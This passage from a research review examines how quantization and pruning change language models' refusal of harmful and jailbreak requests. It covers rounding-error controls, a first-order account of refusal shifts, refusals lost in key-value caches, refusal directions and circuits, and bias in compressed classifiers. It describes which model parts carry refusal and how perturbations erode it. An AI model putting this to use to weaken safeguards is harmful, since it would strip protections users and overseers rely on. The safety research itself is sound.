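- The scaled errors are half of E and twice E.

For the four weights rounded at the start of this report, E was (0, 0.02, 0.02, −0.04). A shuffled version might be (0.02, −0.04, 0, 0.02), and the mirrored version is (0, −0.02, −0.02, 0.04). All three have the same squared error, 0.0024.

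Kaya ran the full set of controls only for the two combinations of model and test that had shown a shift. Four controls for Qwen3-4B in the forced-start test, where the 4-bit build had not shifted, all stayed within 1.1 points of the original. For the two full sets, the shifts in percentage points were:

| Build | Harmful replies, Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Compliance, Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
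| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The random errors produce shifts that average close to zero, and the mirrored error reverses the sign of both estimates. Neither mirrored result is statistically significant on its own, but both differ clearly from the real build's results. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error and is not a general response to any disturbance of the model.

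The conclusion is less secure for Llama. All three shuffled errors lowered its compliance, by 4.8 points on average, which is almost half the real shift. The six random draws have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with 2.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. An error unrelated to rounding might therefore occasionally shift Llama's compliance as far. But this variation makes size an even worse predictor, because errors of equal size moved Llama's compliance by anywhere from −10.3 to +6.5 points.

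Other compression methods produced different shifts too. The AWQ and GPTQ builds have the same format and 4.5 bits per weight as the default 4-bit build. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points, and its build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly (−1.2 and +2.5), although it flipped 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's.

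These results come from small models, greedy decoding and mostly short, truncated replies. Only the forced-start comparison of the default 4-bit builds has human labels, all by Kaya. Those labels suggest that the judge misses harmful replies. The shifts also depend on narrow conditions. Neither Llama nor Qwen2.5-3B shifted when given the jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant opening.

### Why a quadratic cost misses the shift

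Kaya doesn't relate these results to distortion measures, so the following explanation is an inference. Every cost of the form E′HE is the same for E and −E, because the two minus signs cancel. KL divergence has this symmetry for small errors, since it is at its minimum when the error is zero. But the share of prompts a model complies with, c, is usually not at a minimum or maximum in the original. Its expansion therefore keeps a first-order term:

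c(W + E) − c(W) ≈ g·E + ½E′KE,

where g is the gradient of c with respect to the weights and K contains its second derivatives. Mirroring the error reverses the sign of g·E and leaves the other term unchanged. Half the difference between the real and mirrored shifts therefore estimates g·E, which comes to +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama. Half the sum estimates the second-order term, +1.6 and −3.3 points. In both models the first-order term is the larger one.

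The scaled errors support this reading. Doubling an error should double a first-order effect and quadruple a second-order one:

| Measurement | Half the error | Real error | Twice the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, predictive loss (nats) | 0.033 | 0.144 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, shift (points) | +2.7 | +6.2 | +10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, predictive loss (nats) | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, shift (points) | −5.8 | −10.3 | −17.8 |

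Kaya built the scaled and mirrored errors at 16 bits, where the real error gave shifts of +4.8 and −10.7, close to those of the actual 4-bit builds. The shifts grow roughly in proportion to the error, while the predictive loss grows at least as fast as its square. Small errors therefore look safer on a likelihood check than they are. Half of Llama's rounding error gives a predictive loss of 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a perplexity test to detect, yet it lowers compliance by 5.8 points. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which allows a change of up to 14 points over eight tokens at that divergence.

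The number of bits should have a similar effect. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) derives that symmetric, zero-mean noise at b bits causes an average loss proportional to 2^(−2b), because the first-order term cancels. If the noise is biased, a signed term proportional to 2^(−b) remains and can dominate. For refusal, the first-order term cancels only in an average over many random errors, as it nearly did in Kaya's controls. A developer releases one build with one error, so the term does not average out. Going from 4 bits to 8 shrinks that error about sixteenfold, which would reduce a typical first-order shift of 7 points to less than half a point. This is consistent with the small shifts at 8 bits.

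Zheng, Qin and colleagues explain that second-order compression methods assume the first-order term of the loss is negligible in a well-trained model. That assumption doesn't carry over to the refusal rate, because training never brought it to a minimum or maximum.

To account for the shift, a distortion measure can add the square of the first-order term:

E′HE + λ(g·E)² = E′(H + λgg′)E.

This is a safety-weighted cost of the kind proposed earlier, with H_safety equal to gg′. It penalizes error in a single direction, that of g, and doesn't restrict error at right angles to it. Suppose there are two weights, H is the identity matrix, g is (1, 1) and λ is 1:

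| Error E | E′HE | g·E | Cost with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, 0.03) | 0.0025 | 0.07 | 0.0074 |
| (0.04, −0.03) | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0026 |

The original measure gives the two errors the same value, while the new one gives the second a lower value. In a model with billions of weights, bringing g·E close to zero should require rounding only a small share of them differently, so the protection might reduce accuracy only slightly.

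The new measure still gives E and −E the same value, because it penalizes a shift toward refusal as much as a shift toward compliance. A developer concerned only about lost refusals could apply the penalty only when the sign of g·E indicates a shift toward compliance, but would then have to check for over-refusal.

A matrix that averages ∇p ∇p′ over prompts, like the one derived from codecs earlier, instead measures the average squared change in p, the probability that a reply opens with a refusal. This equals the square of the average change plus the variance of the change across prompts. Suppose one build raises p by 10 percentage points on half the prompts and lowers it by 10 on the rest. Its average squared change is 0.01, but its shift is zero. Another build lowers p by 5 points on every prompt, so its average squared change is only 0.0025, but its shift is −5 points. The averaged matrix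 scores the second build as better, even though that build refuses less often overall. Because the averaged matrix in effect penalizes flips and gg′ penalizes shifts, a developer who cares about both would need both terms.

### What estimating the gradient would require

The vector g has one entry per weight, so storing it takes about as much memory as the model, far less than a full sensitivity matrix. Computing it is harder because a judge's label isn't a smooth function of the weights. One workaround is to differentiate the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, which takes one backward pass per prompt. But this misses replies that open with a refusal and then comply, and Qwen2.5-3B wrote many of those. The alternative is to sample complete replies y from the original, have a judge label them, and use

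g = average of s(y) · ∇ln P(y),

where s(y) is 1 if the reply complies and 0 if it doesn't. This uses the same outcome as the safety test, but the estimate is noisy and needs many labeled replies per prompt.

Kaya's measurements suggest that the projection onto the refusal direction would be a poor replacement for the judge, although it is smooth and easy to compute. The real error moved both models the expected way along the refusal direction, and the mirrored error moved them the opposite way. But in Qwen2.5-3B, a Gaussian error lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, nearly as much as the default build's 0.80, and neither changed behavior significantly. Across 15 builds of this model, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44, which is not significant. For Llama, it was −0.54 across 14 builds, which is barely significant.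 The build with twice the error had Llama's largest drop in compliance, but its projection moved toward answering.

The gradient g also depends on the prompts. The same 4-bit error shifted Llama by 10.3 points on jailbreak prompts and not at all in the forced-start test, so g must differ between the two. A developer would need a separate direction for each kind of prompt, including kinds that attackers have not invented yet. Prompts that the original model almost always refuses are of little use for estimating g, because the probability of complying is already near zero, so the gradient is small and a poor guide to borderline cases.

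One could test the whole idea directly with Kaya's builds by computing g for the original Llama, multiplying it by each build's error, and checking whether the products predict the measured shifts.

### Noise, shrinkage and offset

Other researchers study how compression changes a decision's margin, meaning how far the chosen option's score lies above the alternative's. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, fitted the relationship

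m_compressed = a·m + b + noise

to reward models, which score replies so that software can pick the better one. The three parts have different effects. Noise flips close decisions in both directions. An a below 1 shrinks every margin. The offset b moves all margins the same way, so it produces a net shift, as g·E does for refusal.

The evidence for noise is good. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 31% for a margin of half a σ and 2% for a margin of two σ. In 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method, Shewale and colleagues found that 89–100% of flips had margins below two σ, though the formula predicted somewhat too many flips overall. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar concentration for a model answering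 questions with a fixed set of options, where questions on which the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16% of all questions but at least 86% of the flips in each build.

*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026), as described by Kaya, compares how uniform random noise in the weights and real 4-bit error affect the first-token margin of refusals. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. A first-order theory would predict this, since the error E changes the margin m by about ∇m·E, and a small margin needs only a small change to flip. But the noise model predicted too few flips, so real rounding error does more damage to refusals than its size alone would suggest, at least at the first token.

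Shrinkage is more disputed. Kaya, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (August 2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. They found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Shrinkage alone can't flip a greedy decision, because a margin that shrinks from 2 to 1.2 still favors the same option. But a smaller margin makes it easier for noise, an offset or a jailbreak to flip the decision. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the idea on a small model that chooses among named options and found an offset, not shrinkage. Shewale and colleagues observed shrinkage with simple 4-bit rounding, but including a and b improved their predictions of new flips in only 17 of 30 cases. Shrinkage, offsets and noise probably all occur, in proportions that vary with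 the model and the method.

These studies suggest that the original model's margins can identify which decisions are likely to flip, but not whether those flips will be helpful or harmful. On comparisons with deliberately misleading answers, the 4-bit format NF4 caused 73 harmful and 35 helpful flips in one family of reward models, but 13 harmful and 41 helpful flips in another. Changes in refusal also went in opposite directions in Kaya's models.

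Symmetric noise can also shift the refusal rate if more close decisions lie on one side of the boundary. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 70 prompts and narrowly answers 30, and noise flips a fifth of each. The model loses 14 refusals and gains 6, a net loss of 8. A mirrored error would on average cause the same loss, so this effect belongs to the second-order term. It can't explain the parts of Kaya's shifts that changed sign with the error.

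A smaller error in the layers' outputs doesn't guarantee fewer flips. Shewale and colleagues found that GPTQ reconstructed a 1B reward model about three times as accurately as simple rounding, yet GPTQ flipped 9.2% of the model's decisions and simple rounding flipped 7.0%. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves that the rounding with the lower error on calibration data can have the higher error on a new input, as in the earlier two-weight example of GPTQ.

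### Texts that every method damages

In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that damage is predictable. They quantized four models with 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits, using methods that included AWQ and GPTQ. For each of 10,000 web texts, they measured how much worse each quantized build predicted the text than the original model did. This damage had an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of builds, where both builds in a pair came from the same model. About two thirds of the texts in one build's most damaged 10% were also in another build's most damaged 10%.

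The original model's activations largely predict which texts these are. Texts with smaller activations in the residual stream had larger errors, with correlations between activation size and error of −0.58 to −0.83 at the last layer of 3-bit models. This is surprising, since large activations usually magnify rounding errors. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the normalization step before each block of weights, which rescales the activations and suppresses many outliers. After this step, texts with few outliers have larger activations than other texts, and these amplify the errors in the weights.

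This seems to conflict with Kaya's finding that methods at the same bit width affect refusal differently. The two results are compatible if one distinguishes the amount of damage from its direction. When a text makes the model sensitive to errors, almost any error of a given size will worsen the model's performance on that text, so different methods do damage on the same texts. The sign of a refusal shift depends on g·E, which can be positive for one method and negative for another. Chang and colleagues didn't test refusal, so it is unknown whether different methods also flip the model's decision to refuse on the same harmful requests. If they do, a developer could use the original model to find fragile prompts and concentrate the safety tests on them.

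### Two verdicts on AWQ

Kaya and Kadadekar got different results for AWQ on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ build refused 22.7 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ build complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original (+1.0 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +4.8). The GPTQ results differ even in direction, because refusal fell by 20.9 points in the audit, while compliance fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's build.

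Two AWQ builds of the same model can contain quite different errors, because AWQ's result depends on the calibration data, the software and the group size. If the shift in refusal depends on g·E, the two builds can also affect refusal differently.

The prompts differ too. Kadadekar used plainly worded harmful requests, while Kaya tested this AWQ build only on jailbreak prompts. This difference can matter a lot, since Llama's default 4-bit build had a large shift on one set of prompts and none on the other.

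The studies also label replies differently. The audit's 22.7-point figure is based on how often the model refuses, and Kaya's figure on how often the reply does what the prompt asked. A rambling or evasive reply is neither a refusal nor compliance, so refusals can fall without a matching rise in harmful answers. The audit's figure probably comes from phrase matching, which would exaggerate the drop in refusals if the build words them in new ways.

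The studies agree on Q4_K_M. According to the judge's labels, it barely changed refusal in the audit, and it shifted neither of the models that Kaya tested with it. Running both AWQ builds on both sets of prompts, with one judge labeling all the replies, could show why the studies disagree on AWQ.

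## Whether safety behavior sits in a part of the model that can be protected

Using extra bits to protect safety behavior takes little memory only if refusal depends on a small part of the model. Protecting the wrong part doesn't help, as in the earlier example of the wrong 1%. Researchers have looked for the right part in the weights, the channels and layers of the key-value cache, and directions in the activations.

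Most of this work concerns refusal, which is only one sense of "safety". A model can recognize a request as dangerous and still answer it, so *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition separately, at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. Recognition and refusal could be located in different parts of the model.

### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known figures in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They searched Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but little for ordinary instructions, and found that refusal depended on about 3% of the weights. When they searched by rank, treating each matrix as a sum of simple components, refusal depended on about 2.5% of the components, or fewer than 100 of 4,096.

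Protecting so few weights would add little to the model's size. Keeping 3% of the weights at 16 bits in a 4-bit model adds 0.36 bits per weight, and recording which weights they are adds about 0.19. The total is 4.55 bits per weight, far below the 11.2 that Al Hakim and colleagues needed to protect 60% of the weights.

The 3% are the weights that remain after setting aside those that ordinary instructions also need, so they are not the weights most important for refusal. The weights with the highest safety scores matter for general tasks too, and removing them cut average accuracy on six such tasks from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues also measured importance by setting weights to zero, as pruning does. An indispensable weight can still tolerate rounding to 4 bits, so the 3% figure is more informative about pruning than about quantization.

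Preserving the important weights exactly may not be enough either. After Wei and colleagues trained the 7B model further on 100 harmless examples, it complied with 94% of harmful requests. When they froze about two thirds of the weights during this training, starting with those most important for safety, it still complied with 89%. This suggests a risk for compression but doesn't test it, because training pushes the remaining weights in a consistent direction and rounding doesn't.

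*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller shares. The researchers searched three base models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, for refusal circuits, which are sets of neurons that can together produce refusals. Circuits with 0.74–0.80% of the parameters refused every harmful request in a test set, while the full base models refused only 16–48% of them. The attention layers were left intact in these tests, so the circuits did not produce the refusals on their own.

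Repeated searches of the same Llama model found different circuits. On average, two circuits shared only 26% of the neurons found in either one. Chance would give about 0.4%, so the circuits have a common core, but nearly 60% of each one is missing from the other. Evidently, several sets of neurons can produce refusals, and finding one doesn't prove that the intact model relies on it. A distortion measure that protects one circuit may not protect the others. The circuits also change during safety training. Overlap between the circuits at neighboring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over the first 20 checkpoints, so a circuit found in one version of a model may not match the circuit in the next.

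### Refusals lost in the key-value cache

Xu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from compressed models. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits and rounding only the cached keys and values. Their 1,894 prompts include harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and tests of following instructions. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance after rounding. A judge model labeled the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

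With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, 50 out of 328, while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. A perplexity check would have approved this setting. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed ranged from 6 to 2:

| Model | Bits at which refusals collapse | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% at 4 bits |
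| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% at 3 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% at 2 bits |

Perplexity did reveal the problem in Qwen, where it rose 1,803-fold at 6 bits. In Llama it gave a false alarm, rising to 31.0 at 3 bits although only 1.7% of refusals had changed.

The problem also occurs in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With an 8-bit floating-point cache, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals in one format and 7.1% in another. Xu and colleagues report that the larger loss was roughly 150 times that of a simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for the exponent, which leaves fewer to separate nearby values.

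### A weak signal in ordinary noise

Why would refusal break before perplexity does? Xu and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a few directions in which the signal is weak. Let h be an activation vector with d dimensions, and h_S the part of it that lies in a safety subspace with r dimensions. The energy-concentration ratio compares the energy per dimension in the two:

α = (‖h_S‖²/r) / (‖h‖²/d).

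If rounding noise is equally strong in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio in the safety subspace is α times the ratio for the whole vector.

Suppose α = 0.01, the average dimension has an energy of 1, and the noise in each dimension has an energy of 0.001. The overall signal-to-noise ratio is then 1,000, and the noise amplitude is about 3% of the signal amplitude. A safety dimension has an energy of only 0.01, so its ratio is 10 and its noise amplitude is about 32% of its signal amplitude. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require reducing the noise energy by a factor of 100, which takes about 3.3 more bits per safety dimension.

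The weakness comes from the low energy, not from the small number of dimensions. With α = 1, even a single direction would be as robust as the average one. Xu and colleagues did not measure α, so their figure of a 100- to 1,000-fold vulnerability is a hypothesis. They point out that values from 0.001 to 0.01 would explain the gap between perplexity and refusal. Projecting a model's activations onto its refusal directions would test this directly.

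### When outliers set the grid

Real rounding noise also depends on the grid, which an outlier can make too coarse for smaller values, as in the first rounding example. Suppose all the channels of a layer's key vectors share one grid, the widest channel runs from 0 to 14, and the cache stores each value in 3 bits. The grid then has eight levels, spaced 2 apart. If another channel carries refusal information in values between 0 and 1, those values all round to 0 and the information is lost. With its own grid, that channel would have steps of 1/7.

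The mean squared rounding error grows with the square of the range. Giving every channel its own grid therefore reduces the error in the safety channels by the fraction

1 − R_S²/R²,

where R is the widest range in the layer and R_S² is the mean squared range of the safety channels. In the example this is 1 − 1/196, or 99.5%. If the safety channel ran from 0 to 12.6 instead, the reduction would be only 19%, because the shared grid already suits it. Two safety channels with ranges of 1 and 14 would give 50%.

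Per-channel reduction, or PCR, is the equivalent measure for behavior. Xu and colleagues round one layer at a time to find the one that costs the most refusals. They round that layer once with a shared grid and once with separate grids, and compute

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate grids) / (refusals lost with a shared grid).

For layer 3 of Mistral 7B the losses were 7.9% and 34.2%, so PCR is 77%.

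From this they derive three failure modes. In the first, "outlier-crushes-safety", the safety channels have narrow ranges and PCR is above 70%, so finer grids should help. In the second, "outlier-as-safety", refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves and PCR is below 30%, so finer grids should do little. In the third, "multi-layer dilution", so many layers contribute to refusal that repairing one isn't enough.

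No model in the study had a PCR below 30%, so the second mode remains theoretical. Some of the estimates are unreliable. Gemma's PCR of 100% is based on about three lost refusals, and Yi-1.5 9B scored 50% in the original test but 90% on 200 new prompts.

An experiment with rotation, which spreads the magnitude of outliers over many channels before rounding, gives better evidence that outliers play a role. At 2 bits, rotation cut Gemma's losses from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%.

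### What the repairs protect

Xu and colleagues use PCR and the number of sensitive layers to choose between two repairs. One keeps the most sensitive layers of the cache at 16 bits. The other, Group-64, gives every group of 64 channels its own grid. Here are six of the nine main models:

| Model | Bits | Repair | Extra cache memory | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
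| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | Group-64 | 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | Group-64 | 3% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 3 | Group-64 | 3% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | Group-64 | 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The repairs recovered over 97% of the lost refusals in Qwen and about half in Mistral.

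Protecting selected layers fails when refusal depends on many of them. In Mistral, rounding any one of 12 layers removed more than 10% of refusals. With three layers kept at 16 bits, the loss was still 13.7%, and no selection of layers gave a statistically significant improvement. Phi-3.5-mini needed almost half of its layers protected.

Layers also interact. Qwen lost 0.6% of its refusals when the first three layers of its cache were protected, but 5.8% when the fourth was protected too. A distortion measure that adds up weighted layer errors can't represent this, because removing the error from another layer would always lower the total.

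Seven of the nine main models received Group-64, which treats all layers and channels alike. Its success shows that coarse grids damage refusal, but an engineer can use it without knowing which layers or channels refusal depends on. PCR predicts only roughly how much finer grids will help. At 2 bits, DeepSeek and Qwen each recovered 22% of their lost refusals with KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own grid, although their PCRs were 88% and 55% respectively.

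Qwen is the clearest case of safety behavior depending on a small part of the model. Rounding the cache of its first layer alone to 3 bits eliminated 68.8% of refusals. But the damage from rounding Qwen's cache was hardly specific to safety. With all layers at 6 bits, perplexity rose sharply and the share of formatting instructions Qwen followed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. A distortion measure that ignored safety would probably have protected the same layer.

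The keys are a more general location for damage to safety behavior. In eight of the nine main models, rounding only the keys caused between 76% and 102% of the damage from rounding both keys and values. The figure can exceed 100% because rounding the values too makes some harmful replies incoherent, and the judge counts those as refusals. In Qwen at 4 bits, rounding only the keys lost 92.2% of refusals, compared with 0.6% for rounding only the values. The keys also had larger squared errors, so they would also get some priority under ordinary distortion measures.

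A sensitivity matrix built from the probability that a reply opens with a refusal could miss most of the damage in Mistral. Only 8% of Mistral's lost refusals differed from the original at the first token, while all of Qwen's did.

### One refusal direction or several

Penalizing errors along a single refusal direction would be simpler than protecting layers. In quantized models, though, that direction may need little protection. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili compared the refusal directions of two Llama chat models with those of their compressed versions. The cosine similarities were:

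| Compression | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, calibrated on general instructions | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Pruning by weight size | 0.337 | – |

Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every version they tested, but pruning often changed which direction it was. They believe this explains why quantized models tend to be safer than pruned ones.

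That explanation is incomplete. The quantized builds in Kadadekar's audit kept their refusal directions, but some still lost most of their refusals. The explanation also fits the pruned models poorly, because the Wanda builds calibrated on refusals moved further from the original direction than those calibrated on general instructions, yet resisted attacks better. With refusal calibration, adversarial suffixes (strings added to a request to defeat refusal) worked 13% of the time instead of 24% on Llama 2, and 4% instead of 13% on Llama 3. Some of the low similarities may also arise because the best direction in a pruned model often came from a different layer or token position.

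The same comparison is modest evidence that putting harmful requests in the calibration sample preserves refusals. The evidence is only modest because the calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench.

Chhabra and Khalili also strengthened the original refusal direction in one layer of each pruned model. In the pruned Llama 2 model calibrated on refusals, this lowered compliance with plain harmful requests from 17 in 100 to about 10. Accuracy on general tasks changed by at most two points. So strengthening a single direction can help repair a pruned model, even if the direction's angle doesn't predict how safe the model is.

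Other researchers have found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, ambiguous and impossible requests. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

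Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. If rounding noise is equally strong in every direction, removing all of it along one of them removes only 25% (0.5²) of the squared noise along the other. A measure that protects one kind of refusal would therefore give other kinds only limited protection.

The kinds of refusal are not fully separate, however. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of the directions made the models refuse more, with about the same increase in over-refusal whichever direction was used. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. Refusals of incomplete or impossible requests also depended on components that the direction for harmful requests did not capture.

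In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions in which the weights are non-negative, and the largest cone they found had five dimensions. They also caution that two directions at right angles can still influence each other in later layers.

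Five dimensions are still very few in an activation vector with thousands, and protecting five directions would add little overhead compared with protecting one. These results are therefore consistent with safety behavior having a compact location, although part of that location is easier to miss when it spans several directions. Kaya's experiments raise a separate doubt, because the projection onto a single refusal direction poorly predicted changes in behavior.

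### Overlap with general ability

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has its own subspace. They studied further training rather than compression, in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. For each model, they extracted the largest directions of the change in weights from the base model to the aligned one. If these directions were specific to safety, training on harmful examples should disturb them more than training on math problems.

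The same share of an update fell within these directions whether the training had taught math or harmful behavior. In both cases, when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only that part of the update, it had more effect than an equally large part in random directions. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

They also compared the main subspaces of different updates. With k_V and k_W for the dimensions of two subspaces, and Q_V and Q_W for matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them, the overlap is

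‖Q_V′Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W).

The overlap score is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. The largest overlap was between harmful training and math training, although one would expect it to be between alignment and harmful training, which have opposite effects on safety. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts also sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those from math prompts.

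This conflicts with the results of Wei and colleagues less than it seems to. Both studies found that the parts of a model with the most influence on safety also matter for general ability. Wei and colleagues then excluded the shared parts and found that a small safety-specific part remained in Llama 2 Chat, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues examined the largest directions without excluding any.

Overlap between safety and general ability is a serious problem for a defense that filters harmful updates out of training, because the filter also removes useful learning. A distortion measure only determines where compression is precise, so overlap makes extra weight for safety redundant rather than harmful. Suppose errors in two directions have general importances of 10 and 1. If their safety importances are also 10 and 1, the sums are 20 and 2, and the bit allocation stays the same because the ratio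 is unchanged. If the safety importances are 1 and 10, the sums are 11 and 11, and the first direction no longer gets 1.7 more bits than the second. Extra weight changes the allocation only to the extent that safety and general ability depend on different things.

### Training refusal to depend on more of the model

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) change the model rather than the distortion measure, training it so that its refusals depend less on a few neurons. In tests on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this training made the models much more resistant to attacks on individual neurons or on a single refusal direction. The models also resisted many ordinary jailbreaks better and largely kept their general abilities. For some attacks, the success rate fell by up to about 90%.

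If the method works as intended, giving a small region extra weight in the distortion measure would help less, because fewer refusals would depend on any one region. The model wouldn't necessarily tolerate rounding better, since rounding disturbs all components and attacks hit only selected ones. The cache study suggests that spreading refusal over many layers doesn't guarantee that it survives rounding. Mistral's refusals depended on many layers, yet it lost some refusals at 4 bits, while Gemma lost almost none.

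### Which locations the evidence supports

For the key-value cache, the evidence favors protecting the keys in most of the models tested and the first two layers in Qwen2.5 7B. In other models, finer quantization grids preserve many refusals without anyone having to locate the refusal behavior.

The case for protecting specific weights is weaker. Refusal depends on a small share of the weights in Llama 2 Chat, and small circuits can produce it in three base models. But these findings come from switching parts of a model off, so they don't establish that storing those parts more precisely would preserve refusals in a 4-bit build. Establishing that would require the comparison with a random set of weights described earlier. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that researchers have examined have few refusal directions. Pruning can change these directions considerably, while quantization barely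 moved them in the two Llama models, so protecting them is more promising for pruning.

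## Whether protecting one behavior protects the others

Giving part of a model more precision takes bits from the rest. In the earlier bit-allocation example, errors in the important weights count 100 times as much as others and the budget averages 4 bits per weight. The cost to the other weights depends on how many weights the objective protects:

| Share of weights protected | Bits for protected weights | Bits for the rest | Squared error in the rest, relative to equal bits |
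|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.29 | 3.97 | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 6.99 | 3.67 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 5.66 | 2.34 | 10 times |

If refusal depends on 1% of the weights, protecting it should do little harm to other behaviors. But it also doesn't protect a behavior that depends on other weights, such as treating social groups alike. Only the general part of the objective protects that behavior, and it may provide very little protection if the behavior rarely matters in ordinary text.

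### Errors that gather on rare cases

Image classifiers provided early evidence that compression can damage rare cases while average accuracy changes little. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 classifiers without pruning and 30 at each of several pruning levels, then tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 classes accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. The classes that fared worse than average lost far more accuracy than the others gained.

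At the 5% significance level, about 50 classes would seem affected by chance alone, so the 68 that stood out at 30% pruning are weak evidence of a real effect. The 637 are far more than chance would explain. Two kinds of 8-bit quantization affected 119 and 144 classes, fewer than pruning half of the weights did.

Most of the images whose predicted label changed were difficult. The unpruned classifier labeled about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images and 9% of the others. Some of the apparent damage therefore involves images with no clear right answer.

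*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) compared the effects of pruning across social groups. The classifier decided whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rate at which the classifier mistakenly labeled men as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for everyone else.

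Those are relative increases from low rates. In absolute terms, the rate rose from 0.9% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for the others. The classifier also missed more blond people, with a smaller increase for men (63% to 68%) than for the others (19% to 27%). The difference by age is easier to interpret. Total errors rose by 49% for older men and by 8% for young men.

In both studies, pruning took place during training, so the training loss determined what the remaining weights preserved. That loss is an average over images, and rare groups contribute little to it. Giving refusal more weight in the loss would correct this for refusal but not for other rare cases.

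### Stable bias scores and changed answers

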